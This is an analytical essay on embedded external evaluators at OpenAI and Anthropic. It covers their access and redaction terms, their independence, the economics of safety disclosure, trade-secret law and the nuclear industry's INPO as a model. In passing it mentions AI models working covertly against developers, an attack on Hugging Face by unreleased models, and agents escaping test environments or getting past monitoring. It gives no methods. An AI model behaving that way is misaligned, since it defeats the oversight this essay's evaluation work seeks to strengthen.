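The subjects of the OpenAI assessments matter as much as their length. Apollo is to examine whether models work covertly against their developers, METR whether a large training run produced misaligned behaviour, and Transluce how good OpenAI's own tests for such behaviour are. These questions concern the models and the know-how of the people who test them. No one has been assigned to find out what happens at OpenAI when a tester objects to a launch.

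Anthropic describes the role more broadly and expects embedded evaluators to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models, speak directly to employees, and check whether the company keeps its commitments. An evaluator with that access could verify several of the figures proposed earlier, such as how many launches a safety review had changed. But METR's first major report from the inside was on a different subject.

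Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while saying in the same announcement that the money for such work should come from a shared pool or from governments. Anthropic explains that neither source exists yet. Before these agreements, METR's policy was to take no payment from labs for evaluations, though it accepted free access and computing credits.

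Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories it fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", in Apollo's words.

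According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can request redactions. A stricter term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the kind of model that has done the most documented damage. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results.

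METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can all disclose when redactions affect their conclusions, much as California requires a lab to describe what it redacts from its safety framework. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has also promised to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

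### Conversations that OpenAI has to confirm

Apollo also agreed not to publish anything it learned from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition matters a great deal for verifying culture. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI lists employee discussions and attestation among the general protocols of its programme, so the rule probably applies to other evaluators too.

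OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a rule like this. An employee can be wrong, or may be repeating gossip about another team. Financial auditors don't rely on conversation alone either. They look for supporting documents and have managers sign a letter confirming their main statements. But if the managers refuse to sign, the auditor normally can't give the company a clean opinion and may resign. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, the only consequence is what readers infer from the refusal.

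Suppose the engineer who only wrote a note tells an evaluator that her manager brushed it aside. OpenAI could confirm this, but its lawyers would be reluctant because California is already suing the company over its culture. The evaluator could look for the note if OpenAI gives the evaluator access to where it is stored. If the engineer had only spoken to her manager, there would be no note. The evaluator could then publish that OpenAI had declined to confirm an employee's claim, but this would be much less alarming than the claim itself.

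The rule would also bias what the public reads. Suppose Apollo's team hears 20 significant things from staff, ten favourable to OpenAI and ten unfavourable. OpenAI attests to all the favourable ones and four of the others, and Apollo proves two more. Apollo can then publish 16 findings, ten of them favourable, so a culture that staff described as evenly mixed looks mostly good. If Apollo also reports the remaining four refusals and the subject of each, an attentive reader can correct for most of the bias. The right to report refusals is therefore very valuable, provided that Apollo reports each one instead of covering them all in one general sentence.

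How staff feel is even harder to confirm. OpenAI can hardly attest that its employees are afraid to delay a launch, and no document would prove it. An anonymous survey run by the evaluators might count as independent proof, and even if it didn't, it would be better evidence than a few conversations.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo's evaluators may speak to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a complaint about her manager is unlikely to talk to them on those terms, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, one of them apparently over his communications with METR.

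Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Slack messages are arguably better evidence of culture than interviews, since staff wrote them with no evaluator in mind. But they also include personal matters and details of unreleased products, which no company would want an outsider to browse.

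OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true, but an evaluator whose access to models helps in judging OpenAI's technical claims still needs access to people to judge how OpenAI makes decisions.

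### What outside reviews have found so far

METR has the longest record of this kind of work. It published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, long before it had staff on site. For that review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and written answers, and let it interview key employees.

METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage people's work, and judged in March that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR based that judgement on five passages the public could not read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

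In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also found that the argument overlooked the danger of AI research speeding up well before machines did all of it. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

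Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, while finding the argument for it poor. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. Few readers outside Anthropic could have judged the conclusion separately from the argument in this way.

The miscounted answer probably made little difference. If none of 20 people surveyed answers "yes", the true share who would say "yes" could still be as high as 14 per cent. With 19 people, it could be 15 per cent. The small sample is the bigger problem. The mistake is also weak evidence about Anthropic's culture, because we can't tell from one case whether it reflects ordinary haste or a habit of reading doubtful data in the company's favour. Anthropic's response is more useful evidence. METR expected the company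 to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed, and published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what changed.

Having to collect material for an outsider can also be enough to make a lab re-examine it. METR's request for transcripts, for example, led Anthropic's staff to the January hacking incident.

The first big report from embedded work followed on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

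METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. The redactions matter more because of this uncertainty. Readers could fairly safely accept METR's summary if the evidence were clear-cut, but since experts who have seen all of it still aren't sure what it means, other experts would want to examine it too, and only METR and Anthropic have access.

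Even so, according to NPR, the report prompted worry about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Calls for new regulation followed. A company that wanted only reassurance from its evaluators would not have welcomed this reaction.

By November METR had also published separate reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. A series of reviews of the same company is more useful than a single review, because readers can check whether the company has corrected the faults METR found in May.

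### Whether the evaluators can judge what they came to judge

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its programme, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI took the full scope of Apollo's assessment to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen said this mischaracterised the *initial* access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks continued. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

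Chen's point could be fair if OpenAI plans to widen the access later, since Apollo was to work in two stages. But consider what Apollo has agreed to assess:

- that training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- that strong tests don't provoke them into doing so
- that they haven't tried it during internal use
- that their reasoning would give them away if they did

Part of one model's training could support a modest conclusion about rewards, but it has almost no bearing on internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo seems to have gone ahead because it thought a limited pilot could lead to something better.

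Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It also cited METR's view that, for many risks, a company's norms, controls and procedures can matter as much as the model does. Those norms are roughly what the nuclear industry calls safety culture. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a lab's decisions.

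The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to discuss its own working conditions. That counts in favour of the agreement it signed, even if OpenAI has interpreted the rest narrowly.

Evaluators may also lack independence, and better access could make this worse because they would have more to lose by offending the lab. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In accounting, an auditor who had dated or lived with someone she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

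The criticism about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but a lab, unlike a bank, can remove its evaluators. METR has been more independent than its social ties might suggest, since it publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and reported the redactions in November. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't depend on a lab to pay its salaries. Friendship can still influence which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and nobody could detect that from her report.

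Accenture, by contrast, is far too big to depend on this work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and even if Anthropic paid its whole share to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue. Their commercial relationship is the greater concern. Accenture is already the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and it helps other businesses adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe would embarrass it in front of its own clients. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's programmers rely on Claude, so it is debatable whether the firm is operationally independent.

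Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is decent evidence of independence, but it doesn't make the assessment more useful to the public, which will see only the lessons Goodfire publishes.

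In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) also raised doubts about the state of the science. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess. Methods for assessing culture are also inconsistent, and fewer people are expert in them. METR and Apollo mostly employ people who are good at testing models, whereas the Dutch central bank hired organisational psychologists to sit in on board meetings. An evaluation team that took culture seriously would probably want one or two such psychologists.

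Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. It has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Financial auditing has a disclosure rule that would be easy to copy. Companies pay their auditors, so auditors also have a reason to keep their clients happy. But when a listed company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must tell the SEC within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements about the accounts. No such rule covers embedded evaluators. If Apollo left OpenAI next month, OpenAI would not have to give a reason, and investors would have to rely on whatever Apollo's contract allowed it to tell them.

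## Showing safety without giving away trade secrets

When a lab blacks out part of an evaluator's report, readers have to guess whether the missing passage would help a rival or only make the lab look bad. In economists' models of what investors should infer from a company's silence, a believable claim that information must stay secret helps the companies with the worst records most.

### What silence tells an investor

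Suppose each lab has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Each lab knows its score and can either publish it truthfully or withhold it. Investors value a lab at its published score, or at the average score of all the labs that withhold theirs if it doesn't publish.

Suppose labs' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If no lab published its score, investors would value each one at 50, so labs scoring above 50 would publish. The rest would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only the worst lab had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981, and Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

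Real companies keep plenty to themselves. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation, which was that disclosure has a cost. It may be a *proprietary cost*, the loss a firm suffers because rivals can use what it discloses. Call the cost c and measure it in the same points as the score. A lab that scores x ends up with x − c if it publishes. If every lab below some threshold T stays silent, the silent labs average T/2, and a lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

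T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

| Cost of disclosure | Labs that stay silent | Value of a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 10 |
| 40 | 80% | 40 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

If disclosure costs 10, investors can still tell that a silent lab is among the worst fifth. If it costs 40, a lab scoring 79 and a lab scoring 1 both stay silent, and investors value each at 40. They undervalue the better lab by 39 points and overvalue the worse one by the same amount.

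Labs with poor scores also gain if investors overestimate the cost of publishing. Suppose the true cost is 10, but the industry has convinced everyone that it is 40. Investors then value a silent lab at 40. A lab scoring 30 would be left with 20 if it published, so it stays silent. So does every other lab scoring below 50, whereas only those below 20 would if investors knew the true cost. It is therefore worth checking each secrecy claim instead of accepting that AI is a secretive business.

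A lab can also stay silent because it has no information to report. Smith describes a model by the economist Ronald Dye in which some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. If half the labs have never measured their safety, the formula in Smith's notes gives a threshold of about 41. Labs that scored below this can stay silent and pass for labs that never measured their safety. A rule requiring every lab to keep a log of safety objections would remove this excuse, even if the log stayed private.

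These models assume that managers care only about the current share price. Smith points out that real managers often publish bad news, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. The models also assume that a published score is verifiable. No auditor can certify that a lab has a strong safety culture, so a careful lab has no verifiable score to publish and unravelling can't begin. Unravelling could begin with narrower claims, such as how quickly the lab reports incidents.

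How much a disclosure harms a lab depends on what rivals could do with the information. Smith notes that evidence of strong demand for a product can attract competitors, while evidence that a company is ahead technically may put them off. A low rate of escapes from test environments looks more like evidence of a technical lead. Rivals would learn that they were behind, but not how to catch up. Disclosing the containment method behind the low rate could do more harm, because rivals could copy it.

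### What the law treats as a secret

The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, gives three conditions for a trade secret under federal law. People who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to easily discover it by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because it is secret.

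A red team's collection of prompts that break a model would probably qualify as a trade secret, and a clever combination of public tests might too. A tester's skill at noticing when a model has recognised a test would not, because the law doesn't count skills that employees develop at work as trade secrets.

Publishing a trade secret destroys it, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million studying its pesticides' effects on health and the environment, and it had to give the studies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell the pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to publish most data of this kind. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without paying.

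The Court agreed that such data could be property. But it held that Monsanto had no claim over anything it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew the terms and chose to sell pesticides anyway. Monsanto could have a claim over data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, because the law then promised to protect trade secrets. A government that wants to publish labs' safety data would be wise to say so before collecting them. The reasoning fits best where a company needs permission to sell its products, which American AI labs currently don't.

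In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to publish what the tests found about harm to people and wildlife, but not manufacturing processes unless this was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. A similar law for AI might make public how often a model helped with requests for dangerous chemistry, but keep the requests confidential.

A footnote in the judgment comes close to distinguishing trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing. The Court wrote that if publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company loses profits because customers value the product less, not because it has lost an advantage over competitors, so the government has not taken a trade secret. The case was about compensation, and a court deciding whether a lab may redact a number under California's law wouldn't have to follow it. Still, the reasoning would make it hard to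 argue that the number of overruled safety objections is a trade secret.

American law on public access to government records gives companies more room to keep embarrassing facts private. Anyone can request a federal agency's files under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold confidential business information. For 45 years, courts commonly asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, in a case over a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop took in food stamps.

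The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that, under the new test, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. If a lab gave a federal regulator its count of overruled objections, which it had always kept private, and the regulator had promised to keep it private too, the count might be confidential without the lab having to show that a rival could use it. The regulator can prevent this claim of confidentiality by telling labs beforehand that it will publish the figure.

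### Whether companies hide more when secrets are worth more

It is hard to test whether companies withhold information to protect it from competitors, because managers who give that reason may be hiding poor results. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) addresses this problem by using court decisions that adopted a doctrine called *inevitable disclosure* in various American states at different times. The doctrine lets a judge stop someone from taking a job in which she could hardly avoid using her old employer's secrets. When secrets are less likely to leave with staff, a company loses more by publishing them, so the decisions strengthened this reason for silence without obviously changing managers' other reasons.

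After a state's courts adopted the doctrine, companies there disclosed fewer customers' names. The effect was stronger in industries where new competitors were more likely to enter. This supports Verrecchia's explanation, although customer names are very different from safety records. California's courts have rejected the doctrine. By the same logic, a lab in San Francisco has somewhat less to lose by publishing a safety method than a lab in a state that has adopted the doctrine, because its rivals may learn the method anyway when they hire its staff.

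Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, found that companies that begin to rely more on trade secrecy disclose less proprietary information but voluntarily disclose more information of other kinds. The length of a lab's reports is therefore a poor guide to how much it withholds.

### Four kinds of safety information

Labs tend to describe everything they withhold as sensitive, but there are at least four different reasons for withholding something:

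- *Commercially secret* information would help a rival compete. An unpublished way of training a model to be honest is an example, if it also makes the model more useful.
- Some information is *dangerous to publish* because it would help someone do harm. The exact steps by which an agent escaped a test belong here until other labs have fixed the same flaw.
- Information can be *private to staff*, such as the name of the engineer who objected to a launch.
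- *Merely embarrassing* information would cost the lab customers, staff or goodwill only because people would think less of it.

A single incident file can contain all four. The ten safety culture indicators proposed earlier are easier to sort, because each published figure usually reveals much less than the records behind it.

| Indicator | The figure itself | The records behind it |
|---|---|---|
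| Time to internal report, time to disclosure, incidents the lab found itself | Merely embarrassing | Partly dangerous, where a flaw is still open |
| Launches changed by safety review, overruled objections | Merely embarrassing | Commercially secret plans, and names private to staff |
| Concerns raised, turnover, staff survey | Merely embarrassing for a whole lab, private for a small team | Mostly private to staff |
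| Resources for safety | Mostly embarrassing; commercially secret if it reveals total computing power | Commercially secret |
| Record of commitments | Already public | Mostly public |

Nearly all the figures could embarrass a lab but wouldn't help its competitors, so it can't fairly cite competition as a reason to withhold them. Privacy is a stronger reason. Suppose five people on a containment team rate their manager's listening at an average of 5.0 out of 7. A sixth person joins, and the next average is 4.5. The total has risen from 25 to 27, so if nobody else has changed their rating, the manager knows the newcomer gave him a 2. The usual remedy is to publish results only for larger groups, but this hides bad managers of small teams.

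### Ways to show part of a record

Suppose staff at a lab filed 40 written safety objections last year and managers overruled nine. The files contain details of unreleased models, the names of the people who objected and two ways of getting past the lab's monitoring. The lab still has several ways to show outsiders something about the nine decisions.

The simplest option is to publish the total, "nine of 40", using a definition that every lab shares. Rivals would learn nothing they could use, and outsiders could compare labs. But the total proves little unless somebody has checked it, and it doesn't distinguish between a manager who overruled a foolish objection and one who ignored a serious warning.

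A lab can instead publish a summary and give a regulator the full files, which is roughly how the EU's Code works. The regulator can then check whether the summary is fair. The public gains only if the regulator has enough people to read the files and will say so when the summary is misleading. Sharing the files also adds one more place they could be stolen from.

A trusted assessor can read all nine files and publish a judgement, for example that managers gave good reasons in seven cases. Readers then learn something about the quality of the decisions that they could not learn from a total. But they must trust the assessor's skill and independence, and the redaction terms in the current agreements show how much of the supporting evidence a lab may withhold.

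Delaying publication works because trade secrets lose value over time. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on the model, that the threshold for disclosure falls as the proprietary cost falls. Suppose the cost of publishing the nine files starts at 40 and falls by 46 per cent a year, the rate at which high-technology research loses value, according to Ewens and colleagues. The cost would be about 22 after one year and 12 after two. The share of labs that preferred not to publish would fall from 80 per cent to 43 and then 23 per cent.

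Two years is a long time in this industry, though, and people would already have relied on the models by then. Zhu adds that a manager may delay bad news, hoping that later good news will offset it. A fixed disclosure date would prevent that, provided the lab couldn't extend it.

Under US pesticide law, for the first ten years after the EPA registers a new active ingredient, a rival needs the original company's permission to use its data in an application. For several years after that, the rival can use the data if it offers to pay. This protects the company's investment while letting the public read much of the data, but it depends on a regulator that can refuse an application. By contrast, if an AI lab publishes a containment method today, rivals can use it for free unless the lab has a patent.

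A *cryptographic commitment* lets a lab fix a record now and reveal it later. The lab puts its log of objections through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one comma in the log would produce a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second log that gives the same one. A court that later obtains the log can run the formula and check the result against the published string. The lab should first add a long random number to the file, so that a rival can't guess a short entry, such as "no objections this week", and confirm it by running the formula.

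The matching string proves that nobody has altered the log since the lab published the string, but not that the log was complete or true to begin with. If a manager talked an engineer out of filing her objection, the string would still match the incomplete log. A dishonest lab could also prepare two logs, publish a string for each and reveal only the better one, so labs have to publish their strings in a single public place, limited to one string per lab per day.

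A lab could partly solve the problem by giving a receipt to everyone who files an objection. If the log's hashes are combined in a standard way, a receipt for one entry in a log of 1,000 needs only about ten hashes and reveals nothing readable about the other entries. If the engineer who wrote a note before the launch had such a receipt, she could prove after an accident that her note had been in the log, even if the lab had since deleted it.

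### How nuclear plants grade one another

The American nuclear industry has combined several of these designs for decades. Its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the official report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, describes how INPO worked at the time.

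INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up and reviewing the results. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one review. They looked at safety culture along with equipment, training and maintenance, and avoided checklists because they didn't want plants to tick boxes. When a review finds a serious gap, INPO formally records the gap and its causes and works with the plant to close it, according to its executive Jeff Place in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

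Each site got a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent got a 1, 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. Nobody had received a 5, which would trigger a shutdown, since the late 1980s. Different people saw different parts of the result:

| Audience | What it learned |
|---|---|
| The plant's managers | The full assessment |
| Chief executives of all 26 utilities | Every site's grade, once a year in a private room |
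| The industry's own insurer | The grades, which it could read at INPO's office but not copy |
| The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | General trends four times a year, and serious problems at particular plants |
| Other plants | Useful lessons, without the site's name |
| The public | No grades |

A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the rating to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. This was a small-scale example of unravelling, because everyone at the table could work out that the plants INPO hadn't mentioned had done worse.

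The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged lower premiums to plants with top grades. A private judgement about culture therefore affected what a plant paid each year, without the insurer publishing anything. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and the insurer's board would soon have discussed dropping its cover. No utility had tried this.

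INPO could also be harsh. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, said in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible power in the 1980s and 91 per cent by 2010. He said automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year to none. Ellis was hardly neutral, and regulation and equipment also changed in those decades, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. But the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's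 reviews are far more intrusive than anything his own agency does.

The main argument for keeping the results private is that people speak more freely. INPO's reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The case began in 1984, when a requester asked the NRC for reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. After eight years of litigation, an appeals court ruled seven to four that the agency could withhold them, even though it had the power to demand such information. The Justice Department's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains that the court's rule protected anything a company gave voluntarily and would not customarily make public.

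The confidentiality that allows this candour also kept a plant's rating of 4 from the people who lived nearby and from the utility's shareholders. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

AI labs could copy part of this arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic took a small step in 2025, when each ran its own tests for misaligned behaviour on the other's released models and published the findings. An AI equivalent of INPO would examine the companies as well as their models. Its reviewers could read the nine files on overruled objections, interview the people who wrote them, and give each lab a grade that only the other chief executives, a regulator and an insurer would see.

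Three things made this easier for nuclear power. Plants used a small number of known designs, so visiting engineers could learn fewer trade secrets. Utilities rarely competed for customers as AI labs do. They also had an insurer with leverage over them, whereas insurers have mostly been pulling back from AI. Without pressure from insurers, a lab's investors might force it to join, but only if they knew it had refused.

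INPO, a voluntary body, is also having trouble getting newcomers to join. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Several others said they might join later. Aalo Atomics, for example, wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small reactors before committing. Scott Morris, an industry consultant, said that such companies question anything that doesn't directly contribute to profit. Frontier AI labs are more like these start-ups than like electric utilities.

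### Whether labs should share safety methods with rivals

Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the Oil Spill Commission in 2010 that "Safety is not proprietary". He said Exxon shared its best practices with other companies and tried to learn from theirs. Companies also have a selfish reason to share, because one company's accident can hurt the whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the government suspended deepwater drilling even for companies that had nothing to do with it. The NRC similarly says that utilities support INPO because any one of them can affect all the others.

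Sharing a safety method can be profitable even for a lab that cares only about profit. Suppose five labs each have a 1 per cent chance a year of an accident so bad that governments would halt the whole industry, costing every lab $50 billion. One lab has a containment method that would cut each rival's risk to 0.8 per cent. Giving it to all four rivals would lower the yearly chance of a halt by about 0.8 percentage points, saving the lab about $400 million a year in expected losses. It should keep the method to itself only if exclusive use is worth more than that. Containment protects bystanders more than customers, so exclusive use may not be worth much.

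The strongest objection to sharing safety knowledge is that the same knowledge often improves capability, as with research on why models lie. Sharing it might therefore make a careless rival more powerful as well as safer. This is a serious concern for training methods, but much less so for incident reports, tests for dangerous behaviour or ways to isolate an agent.

A second objection is that companies won't invest in what they have to give away. The trial judge in Monsanto's case complained that letting competitors rely on its data gave them "a free ride". Making competitors pay for what they use could help, as it does for pesticides, and so could a common fund for safety research.

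Competition law is another worry. Oil executives wanted assurances that nobody would use a joint safety effort as evidence that they had broken antitrust law. Labs that agreed to delay their launches would have more reason to worry than labs that exchanged accident reports, because a joint delay restricts what customers can buy. A government could reduce the risk by specifying which kinds of cooperation it permits.

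The choice of organisation matters too. The American Petroleum Institute already wrote the oil industry's shared safety standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission therefore wanted a separate safety institute, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

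Even generous sharing would spread know-how more easily than culture. From 2004 to 2009, offshore deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Those companies knew how to work more safely because they did so in the North Sea. The commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation.
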